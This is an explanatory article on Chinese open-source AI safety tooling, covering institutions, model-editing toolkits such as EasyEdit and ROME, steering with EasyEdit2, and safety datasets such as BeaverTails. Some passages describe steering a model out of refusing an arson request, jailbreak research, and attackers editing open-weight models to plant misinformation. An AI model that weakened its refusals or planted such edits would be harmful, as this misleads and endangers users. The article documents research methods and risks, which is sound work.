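# Chinese open-source AI safety tools and their use in alignment research worldwide

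## What Chinese open safety tooling is and who makes it

Chinese open-source AI safety tools are the code, datasets, benchmarks and classifiers that universities, state-backed institutes and companies in China publish to make AI models safer or to test how safe they are. Anyone can download them, usually from GitHub, a site for sharing code, or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Most of the well-known ones appeared in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT set off a rush to build large language models in China and elsewhere. They support alignment research, which aims to make models pursue what their developers and users intend and avoid harm.

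The US and Chinese governments compete over AI and restrict trade in parts of it, but researchers in the two countries still exchange safety tools. Some people see this exchange as a basis for coordinating on safety. How plausible that is depends partly on how good the tools are and who uses them.

### Weights, training and testing

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the function does, and a developer sets them by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings and alter it. They usually alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This shifts the weights somewhat from the values set by the first, far more expensive round of training. Fine-tuning on the right examples can teach a model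 to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of bad ones can undo this.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model using people's judgements of its answers. People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these marks to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how much people would like an answer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so a published dataset of them is itself a useful tool.

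A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare two models, or one model before and after a change. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a user's prompt or a model's answer as safe or unsafe. A company can put one in front of a chatbot to block unsafe requests. Researchers also use guard models to grade thousands of answers, more than they have time to read.

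Safety tools are released as open-source code or as open-weight models. Open-source code is published as its programmers wrote it, under a licence that lets anyone inspect, run and change it. The developer of an open-weight model releases the finished weights but may withhold the training data and the code that produced them. Without them, outsiders can use and fine-tune the model but can't check what it learned from or repeat the training. A toolkit for editing models is ordinary open-source code, while a guard model may be only open-weight.

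The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety, or protection against accidents and misuse, and AI security, or protection of the system itself from attack, as Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains. (Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance, according to the Carnegie Council's *Brian Tse*, a profile of its founder.) Official Chinese testing also covers content control. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes an evaluation platform called Fangsheng that checks outputs for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs the platform. A technical standard from TC260, the national committee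 for cybersecurity standards, covers political control over generated text as well as bias and privacy. A high "safety" score on a Chinese test may therefore partly reflect compliance with Chinese content rules, so foreign users need to check the test's categories before using its scores.

### What makes a tool Chinese

Calling a tool Chinese can mean that its authors work in China, that Chinese funders paid for it, or that a team in China maintains it. All three are usually true of a toolkit from a Chinese university, but in other cases only some of them may be. Concordia AI's 2024 list of key Chinese safety groups includes Microsoft Research Asia, which works in Beijing but belongs to an American company. The list also includes the Responsible AI team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Concordia AI left that team off its chart of where the groups are located because researchers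 based in the United States did the relevant work.

Chinese groups have built on methods developed abroad, including RLHF, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed. The American company Anthropic created Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. Staff at Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy, a research institute in Shenzhen, proposed an improved version that pairs each input with guidelines from a library. OpenCompass, a widely used Chinese evaluation platform, includes tests from other groups, such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods.

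Joint authorship also makes it harder to decide which tools count as Chinese. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article on a quarterly index of AI research, reported that about six in ten AI papers involved more than one institution and put international collaborations at 29.9%. Those figures are for AI papers in general, and safety papers may differ. The most workable test is probably whether a team based in China led the work and maintains the release. This test classifies most of the well-known tools easily but leaves some borderline cases, such as ByteDance's.

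### The main producers

Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, makes EasyEdit, a toolkit for editing a trained model's outputs about chosen facts. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong's group released the safety-judgement dataset BeaverTails and the training code Safe RLHF. Yang has also written on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a smaller model learns to correct a larger one's answers. Another Peking University laboratory, for computer vision and digital art, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers found that they could decode a character's beliefs, as the model represents them, from the model's internal activations.

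Tsinghua University in Beijing has several groups working on AI safety. Huang Minlie's Conversational AI group builds safety benchmarks and classifiers. The Statistical AI and Learning Group specialises in attacks. It worked with the company RealAI to test whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, and it devised a way to jailbreak systems made of several cooperating models. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model fails to refuse it. The natural-language group at Fudan University in Shanghai covers a wider range of topics. By spring 2024 it had published on watermarks for machine-written text and on unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. It had also built ToolSword, a framework for testing how safely models use outside software.

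Shanghai AI Laboratory has the largest presence in Chinese open safety tooling. It is a government-backed institute whose main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry. IAPS notes that safety is not its stated focus, but it runs OpenCompass and has published two prominent safety benchmarks: SALAD-Bench, which covers risks ranging from toxic language to help with weapons, and FLAMES, which tests for Chinese values such as harmony alongside standard harmlessness. Its director, Zhou Bowen, introduced the "45-degree line", the idea that a developer should advance capability and safety at the same rate, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* calls this the organising idea of the Chinese field.

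According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou also chairs an official working group that writes domestic standards. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security evaluation. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Because he heads the laboratory, a major maker of open benchmarks, its test categories have an unusually direct route into Chinese practice.

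The much newer Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance publishes tools for testing models against jailbreaks. Its head, Zeng Yi, also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national body made up of many institutes. Several of these institutes contribute to the academy's safety work, which includes Chinese-language classifiers for harmful content. Double posts like Zeng's are common. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Huang Tiejun as both head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed laboratory, and a professor at Peking University.

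Alibaba's Qwen team is the only company group in this first rank. It publishes open-weight general models, which safety researchers use heavily as test subjects, and a family of guard models. Chinese companies as a whole publish far less about safety than about capability. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had results out by launch day. The companies may have run private tests, but outsiders can't use those results, so universities and institutes do most of the public safety work in China.

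### The national safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's official counterpart to the British and US government AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it as a coalition of existing bodies. In Chinese, it is called a research network. Members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and a ministry-run centre for industrial development whose role puzzled Singer and colleagues. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

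Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not test models itself as of June 2025, and it showed few signs of taking on domestic duties. Its main job was to represent China in talks abroad, and it gave a platform to experts with good government connections, such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Its leaders said they had the government's backing. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records that in July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first full session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering.

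The association's members matter more than the association itself to someone looking for tools. Several of them run evaluations, some on content the government dislikes and some on dangers such as models helping people make toxic chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

### How much research there is

Concordia AI publishes the most-cited figures on the size of the field, counting papers on "frontier" safety, meaning severe risks from the most capable models. Its spring 2024 report found an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before. Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition on 14 July in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new report counted about 36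 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The report also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

The 2024 edition covers preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution, but only those on large models or on AI models for scientific research. It therefore excludes much safety work on smaller models, including a good deal of interpretability research. It identifies key groups by the last two or three names on each paper, normally those of the senior people who guided the work. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was listed in that position on three or more papers.

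Concordia AI has changed that threshold at least once. Its list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in spring 2024, although research was growing. A higher threshold had removed five groups, and Concordia AI also merged two at Tsinghua and added four. The later jump from 11 groups to 28 could likewise reflect both real growth and a change of rule, but EconoTimes reports the 2026 figures without giving the rule used. The paper counts are also hard to compare, because the 2024 figure is a six-month average while the later ones are for single months, and papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines. It seems safe to say that output has grown a lot since early 2024, but the nearly fourfold increase suggested by the counts of 15 and 57 is much less certain.

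Papers are also an imperfect proxy for tools. Many come with no code that others could use, and one well-maintained toolkit can matter more than dozens of papers. The 2024 report measures quality only indirectly. Eight of its 11 groups had a senior safety author who had received a best-paper award or nomination, or who appeared in a citation ranking of the top 2% of scientists. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and lagging.

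### Why the work sits in universities and state institutes

Nick Corvino gave one explanation in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", with little philanthropy and few full-time jobs outside established institutions. Companies that sell safety services need customers willing to pay. Someone who wants to work on alignment full time therefore has good reason to join a university or a state laboratory.

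In practice, Chinese law also steers foreign money towards existing institutions. A foreign nonprofit that wants to fund work in China must either register an office there or go through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. In the United States and Britain, by contrast, philanthropic grants pay for many independent safety groups. Donations within China are large but hard to trace. *Giving China 2024*, a survey by Tsinghua's philanthropy institute and the firm Yishan Data, estimated them at 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. It has no separate figure for AI safety, so nobody can yet quantify Corvino's "basically no money".

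Money may not be the only explanation. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a 2023 forum post, blamed attitudes and said that presenting alignment as an altruistic cause was "doomed to fail" in China, but this is one person's impression and is now old. A more mundane explanation is that most Chinese AI research happens in universities anyway. The index that Caixin reported on found that universities and public institutes form the backbone of AI research on the mainland, whereas company research in the United States covers more of the field. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reported that Peking and Tsinghua also top a new ranking of where elite AI researchers work. Safety research would probably be concentrated on campuses even if donors were generous. Corvino's argument better explains why China lacks the independent nonprofits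 found in other countries.

The university setting probably also affects how well these tools are maintained. Universities reward researchers more for new papers than for maintaining code, and the doctoral students who write much of the code leave after a few years. A company or a well-funded nonprofit can pay engineers to maintain a release long after the paper is out.

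## Tools for editing and steering models

A language model repeats facts it learned in training, including wrong and outdated ones, and retraining it to correct a few of them would cost far too much. Knowledge editing changes what a model outputs about a chosen fact by altering a small part of the model, ideally without affecting anything else. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. Zhejiang University's EasyEdit collects editing methods, and its successor, EasyEdit2, collects steering methods. Both appear on most lists of Chinese safety tools, though it isn't obvious how much of this work is about safety.

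### How EasyEdit works

The Zhejiang team started EasyEdit in March 2023 and released a first version that July, according to the project's news log. At the time, each editing method had its own code, input format and tests, so researchers could hardly compare them. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a single interface for these methods.

A user first chooses a method and loads its settings, which specify the model to edit and the layers to change. The user then writes an edit request with a prompt and the new answer the model should give. In the paper's running example, the prompt asks who the president of the United States is, and the new answer is Joe Biden. The user can also add a rephrased prompt for testing.

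The toolkit converts the request into the form the model requires and passes it to a function named `apply_to_model`. Each editing method has its own version of this function, but every version takes the same kind of request and returns the edited model. A user can therefore switch methods by changing the settings, and someone with a new method can compare it with the rest after writing one function. Another setting controls whether the toolkit restores the original weights after each edit or lets edits accumulate, which researchers call sequential editing.

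Finally, EasyEdit tests the model and reports several scores:

- Reliability is the share of edit prompts that now produce the new answer.
- Generalisation is the same for rephrased prompts.
- Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay as they were.
- Portability covers questions that need the new fact plus one more, such as where the president was born.

All ten methods in the 2023 paper came from other groups, and Zhejiang contributed the shared interface and the tests. MEND uses a small extra network, trained in advance, to turn a single example into a change of weights. GRACE stores edits in a table beside the model and applies one when a prompt matches it. ROME finds the layer that seems to hold a fact and rewrites it, and MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once. ROME's developers worked at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel. Some of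 the other methods are Chinese. Wang and colleagues thank a team at East China Normal University for help with MELO and one at the National University of Defense Technology for help with PMET.

### How ROME changes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method that most later work builds on or tries to beat. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and recorded all its activations. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. In a third set of runs they kept the noise but restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring the most influential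 one at the last token of the subject's name brought the probability back to 19.5% on average. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.)

The influential activations mostly came from feed-forward modules in the model's middle layers. Each module ends in a matrix, W, which turns an input vector k into an output vector v. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key that represents the subject and v is a value that carries information about the subject to later layers. To edit a fact, they need a key, a new value and a way to change W.

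The editing method computes the key by running the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averaging the activations at the name's last token. It finds the new value by searching for an output vector that makes the new answer likely while barely changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". The second condition is meant to ensure that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris still treats it as a tower.

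The last step is algebra. Put all the keys already in memory side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values in a matrix V. Assume that training made W the best fit between them, in the sense of least squares. Then

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The new matrix, W′, should still fit the old pairs as closely as possible, but it must satisfy W′k = v exactly. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and the standard way to solve it is to add the constraint with a vector of multipliers, Λ, and set the derivative to zero. This gives

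W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ.

Write C for K Kᵀ, and subtract the first equation from the second:

(W′ − W) C = Λ kᵀ.

Since C is symmetric, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

To find Λ, apply both sides to k and use the constraint W′k = v. Then v = Wk + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, and so

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator is the gap between the value the edit requires and the value the old matrix returns, and the denominator is a single number. Nobody can list all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

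A small case shows what the update does to other facts. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged. Take k = (1,1) and v = (3,1). The gap v − Wk is (2,0), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1 + 1 = 2, so Λ = (1,0). The matrix to add is Λkᵀ = [[1,1],[0,0]], which gives

W′ = [[2,1],[0,1]].

The edited key now returns (3,1), as it should. The key (1,−1), which is at right angles to k, still returns (1,−1), but the key (1,0), which overlaps with k, now returns (2,0) instead of (1,0). In general, the output for another key q changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so an edit leaves a fact unchanged only if this product is zero. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and most pairs of keys overlap far less than k and (1,0) do, but small shifts add up over many edits.

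ROME also edits facts in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. They intended ROME for studying how models store knowledge and said it wasn't practical for large-scale use.

### The results of 2023

Wang and colleagues used EasyEdit to compare eight methods on LLaMA-2 7B, a model from the American company Meta. The facts came from ZsRE, a set of questions and answers with rephrased versions. Seven of the results, in per cent, were:

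| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L (fine-tuning one layer) | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 |
| SERAC (a second model answers edited questions) | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 57.82 |
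| IKE (the new fact goes in the prompt) | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |

One score isn't enough to judge an editing method, as GRACE's row shows. GRACE produced the new answer almost every time someone asked the exact question in the edit request, but almost never when they reworded it.

The portability scores are less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues say that SERAC "completely fails to propagate the edited knowledge", yet it scored 57.82, slightly higher than ROME. GRACE, whose edits hardly ever took effect on a rephrased question, scored within a point of both. An unedited model would therefore probably score close to 57. If so, only IKE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, clearly passed this test.

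These figures also predate fixes to EasyEdit's code. According to its news log, in November 2024 the team fixed computational bugs affecting ROME and MEMIT and corrected a table in another of its papers. The 2023 table isn't mentioned in the log, but the same bugs may have affected it. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, ran ROME with EasyEdit's default settings but dropped MEND after getting strange results, which it attributed to a likely error in the library. Sharing a toolkit makes results easier to compare, but an error in its code can affect every study that uses it.

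### Letting the model answer by itself

A more basic problem was that EasyEdit and most other editing research scored models by "teacher forcing". As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester feeds in the question and the correct answer together and checks the model's prediction at each position. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model predicts "Albert" as the first word, the tester marks that word wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm" for the next prediction. The model may well get the other two words right and score two out of three, although a real user, who can't supply the correct answer, would have got an answer that began with "Albert".

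Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other shortcuts had inflated the results. The team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, its university and the search company Baidu, ran all the methods through EasyEdit. They built a new test, QAEdit, with 19,249 items from three sets of everyday questions. For each model, they used only the questions it had got wrong before editing. They tried six methods on three models, making one edit at a time and restoring the original weights after each.

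Their test differs from older tests in four ways. It puts a task instruction before the question. The model writes its answer one token at a time, building on its own earlier tokens. The model stops by itself, whereas older tests cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. Another language model then judges whether the whole answer is right, while older tests gave credit for each matching token.

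On Llama-2-7b-chat, the editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% in the new test, compared with about 96% in the older kind. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1% and ROME 58.5%, while WISE, a newer method, reached 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. The new questions explain little of the fall, because scores also dropped on the old datasets. On ZsRE, one of those datasets, ROME still succeeded on 74.1% of single edits, down from 96.4%, while GRACE fell from 98.6% to 3.3%.

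Yang and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions. With no task instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%, while letting the model end its own answer lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%. With the instruction, the two drops were from 93.0% to 85.1% and from 78.3% to 55.6%. Changing the stopping rule lowered the score more than removing teacher forcing did in nine of their ten comparisons. Many edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. In the abstract of the final version, Yang and colleagues nevertheless call teacher forcing the most severe problem. This is defensible, since teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, but the experiments suggest that much of the gap comes from models that keep generating text after they have answered. Llama-3-8b isn't tuned for conversation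 and may run on even without editing, so the editing methods may not be the only cause.

Repeated editing worked much less well. After 1,000 sequential edits, the average success rate across all methods and models was about 9%. FT-M had the highest rate, at 40.5%, while ROME's was close to zero. Earlier edits weakened as new ones were added, and the new edits were also less effective.

EasyEdit's developers responded in March 2025 by adding the new evaluation, with code contributed by Yang himself, according to the project's log. The teacher-forcing test remains available, so a paper that reports "results from EasyEdit" may have used either. Researchers have started to switch to free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues, treats free generation as a core measure, and notes that many existing methods do well under teacher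 forcing and much worse without it.

Model editing usually aims to produce a new answer with a small change to the model. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that this goal rewards shortcuts that link a prompt to an output without changing the underlying meaning. Current methods proved fragile on its tests, which include negated questions and requests to check a fact. For example, a model that has really learned the edited fact that the Space Needle is in Paris should deny that it is in Seattle.

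### Protecting the rest of the model

In the toy example above, the update unintentionally changed the output for the key (1,0). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Science and Technology of China and the National University of Singapore, tries to prevent such changes by restricting each update to directions orthogonal to the keys of the protected facts. If K₀ holds these keys, the method builds a projection matrix P such that ΔPK₀ = 0 for any update Δ. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for the protected facts stay the same.

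In the toy example, suppose (1,0) is the key to protect. The update may then change only the second column of W. The smallest such change that sends (1,1) to (3,1) gives W′ = [[1,2],[0,1]]. This keeps (1,0) at (1,0), but it sends (1,−1), whose output ROME's update had left unchanged, to (−1,−1). Protecting (1,−1) as well would leave no room for any edit, because two independent keys span both dimensions. Real models have far more room, but it is still limited.

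The guarantee is also approximate in practice. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and the keys for that many facts use almost every direction at least slightly. They therefore count a direction as free if the protected keys use it very little, as defined by a numerical threshold of 0.01.

Fang and colleagues report that after AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B, in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, against 65.65% for MEMIT. The test used CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that Meng and colleagues had built for ROME. Fang and colleagues also found that adding their projection, which takes one line of code, improved other editing methods. They thank the EasyEdit platform for its support.

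In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, independent researchers Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the released code. They got almost the same main score on LLaMA-3 8B, 99.25%, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. The score for how well the generated text fitted the new fact was 3.44, while Fang and colleagues had reported 32.40. A bug in the text-generation code apparently caused part of the problem. Working around it helped the unedited models, but the edited ones stayed incoherent, and they couldn't tell whether the code or the method was at fault. The main score didn't reveal the problem because it compares only the probabilities of two answers, not the text the model generates.

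Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit on newer models. It worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B (99.8%) but failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 (48.85%) and Google's Gemma-2 (45.25%), probably because their internal layouts differ from those AlphaEdit's code assumes. In a longer test, the protection had failed by 5,000 edits, when all four models scored about 48% or 49%, roughly what guessing between two answers would give. GPT-J, an older open model, was back at 97.83% by 10,000 edits, but the researchers don't know whether this recovery is real.

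They also tested the edited models' safety with XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. LLaMA-3 8B started with the best score, which held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The other three models' scores changed little after an early dip, but they were lower to begin with and had less room to fall. The edits had nothing to do with refusals, so someone who corrects facts in bulk could weaken a model's safety training without noticing unless they test for it.

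### Steering with EasyEdit2

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, moved from changing weights to changing activations. The new toolkit supports several methods, including automatically written prompts, and its main example is contrastive activation addition, which researchers outside China developed. It starts from pairs of texts that differ in the quality to control, such as a polite and an abusive reply to the same message. The toolkit runs both texts through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. Subtracting one set from the other cancels much of what the two texts share and leaves a direction that represents the difference. The steering vector s is the average of these differences over all n pairs:

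s = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the wanted and the unwanted text. When the model later answers a real prompt, the toolkit replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αs. The number α sets the strength. At zero, the model behaves as before, and a user can change α or remove the vector at any time, whereas an edit with the first EasyEdit permanently alters the weights.

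For the safety test, Xu and colleagues built their vectors from 2,000 online comments in a toxicity dataset. They then gave the models 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, and measured how often an automatic classifier rated the output as acceptable:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.29% | 58.38% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 64.72% | 66.88% |
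| LM-Steer (a trained adjustment to the model's output layer) | 63.8% | 73.47% |
| Automatic prompt | 58.96% | 60.13% |

These gains are modest, and even the best result leaves more than a quarter of the outputs above the toxicity limit. The best method on Qwen also made its text somewhat less fluent. Steering towards positive sentiment worked better, raising the share of positive outputs on Gemma from 59.38% to 72.76%. Xu and colleagues used thousands of examples to get their measured results, though they say a single example is enough to steer a model. They also caution that increasing α doesn't reliably strengthen the effect and can make the model's behaviour unstable.

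Neither task provides much evidence about severe risks. Abusive language is a problem for anyone running a chatbot, but a model that is polite more often isn't necessarily less likely to help with a cyberattack, and Xu and colleagues don't measure whether it is.

The toolkit can also make models less safe. In one of the paper's own examples, a model refuses a request for a guide to arson, then agrees to help after steering. The method allows this because the same pairs of texts can produce a vector towards refusal or away from it, depending on which text comes first. The paper warns that deliberately steering a model in a bad direction could produce harmful content, and calls for safety checks whenever people use the toolkit. The code is under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, so these checks are left to the user.

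### Llama Scope

A steering vector made from contrasting texts may mix several things, such as politeness, length and formality. One way to separate them is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, using only a few at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Researchers can check which features are active when a model gives a bad answer, or steer the model by turning a feature up or down.

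Training these networks for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so a published set saves other groups a good deal of work. In 2024, He, Shu and colleagues at Fudan University released one such set, Llama Scope. It consists of 256 sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, covering every layer and the main parts within each layer, in versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Google DeepMind had published a similar set, Gemma Scope, for its own Gemma 2 models a few months earlier, and Fudan extended the approach to another widely studied American model. Llama Scope is mainly for examining a model rather than editing it, so it is useful to alignment researchers whether or not steering works well.

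It isn't clear that sparse autoencoder features improve steering. EasyEdit2 includes a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to refine a contrastive vector. On Gemma, it scored 63.55% in the safety test, slightly below the simpler method, and the two were practically equal on sentiment. Xu and colleagues give no result for Qwen2.5-7B, saying the method doesn't apply to it.

### How much of this is safety work

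Most of the edits EasyEdit's developers tested in 2023 were routine fixes, such as correcting the name of a president. These make a model more accurate but have no particular connection with alignment. A simpler method, just putting the new fact in the prompt, had the best reliability, generalisation and portability in the 2023 results, though it disturbed unrelated answers more.

One argument for counting model editing as safety work is that it can change a model's behaviour. By mid-2024, EasyEdit's documentation included a section on "safety editing", which describes correcting a model's toxic responses with a small amount of data, usually a single example. This is clearly a safety aim, but the doubts about editing facts are more serious here, because a model that still gives dangerous instructions when someone rewords the request is not safe. Removing hazardous knowledge also requires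 an edit that holds for related questions, and these methods have done worst on that property, known as portability.

There is a stronger case for editing as a research tool than as a way to update facts. An AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder, helped pay for ROME. The forum post *But is it really in Rome* describes the ROME paper as one of the most influential in its part of the alignment community, and says many people there were surprised to learn of its limitations. If researchers can predict the effect of rewriting a particular layer, they probably understand something about how the model works. That understanding could eventually help people check a model for hidden knowledge or goals. EasyEdit makes such experiments easier to run.

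Steering is closer to everyday safety work, because its targets include refusals, bias and jailbreaks. So is detoxification by editing. The rest of EasyEdit is only loosely a safety tool, and a count of its users would include many people who only want to correct facts.

All of these methods can also be used to do harm. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that direct editing could add malicious misinformation or bias to a model, and Wang and colleagues gave a similar warning about EasyEdit. An attacker could edit an open-weight model and re-upload it under a trustworthy-looking name. Few users would notice, because an edit with high locality, which developers want, leaves the model behaving normally on everything else. The weaknesses that Yang and colleagues found provide only limited protection against this, since an attacker may need only one false answer to one common question, and these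 methods work best for single edits.

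## Datasets and code for safety training

Safety training fine-tunes a model on human judgements, changing its behaviour more broadly than editing and steering, which adjust a finished model at particular points. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University has released a connected series of datasets and programs for safety training. Ji Jiaming is the first author of most of the papers.

### OmniSafe and the idea of a cost limit

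The series began with code for simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to earn more of it. Reward alone can produce dangerous behaviour. For example, an autonomous car rewarded only for speed may drive recklessly. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which rises when the agent does something dangerous. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost under a limit.

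According to Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) in *OmniSafe*, OpenAI published code for four safe reinforcement learning algorithms in 2019 but never maintained it. Their own library, released in May 2023, offers about 30 algorithms through a common interface. To check the code, they compared its versions of ordinary algorithms, which have no safety constraints, with those in two established libraries. OmniSafe's version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the agent's behaviour, earned more reward than the other two versions on four of six simulated robots. For the safety algorithms, Ji and colleagues say their results agree with the original papers. One of these, PPO-Lagrangian, combines PPO with a cost limit, and the Peking University group soon applied it to language models.

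### BeaverTails

Applying a cost limit to a language model requires a way to measure how harmful its answers are. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected human judgements of harmfulness. Their questions came from datasets by Anthropic and by Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua, and were written to provoke bad answers. Alpaca-7B, a chatbot that Stanford researchers made from Meta's first LLaMA model, wrote several answers to each question.

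The full version has 333,963 labels for 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, because about three annotators judged each pair. The pairs cover 16,851 questions, and 55.36% of the labels are "unsafe". The dataset also has 361,903 comparisons between answers, each with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

A labelling company, AIJet Data, supplied 70 annotators. It chose them from about 200 candidates, who had to match at least 90% of the researchers' own answers on a test. They worked in two stages. First, an annotator read a question and answer together and checked them against 14 categories of harm:

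- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs and weapons
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A question-answer pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A question about how to shoplift could therefore form a safe pair with an answer that warned against it. In the second stage, annotators ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They had to ignore law and morality when judging helpfulness, so a detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

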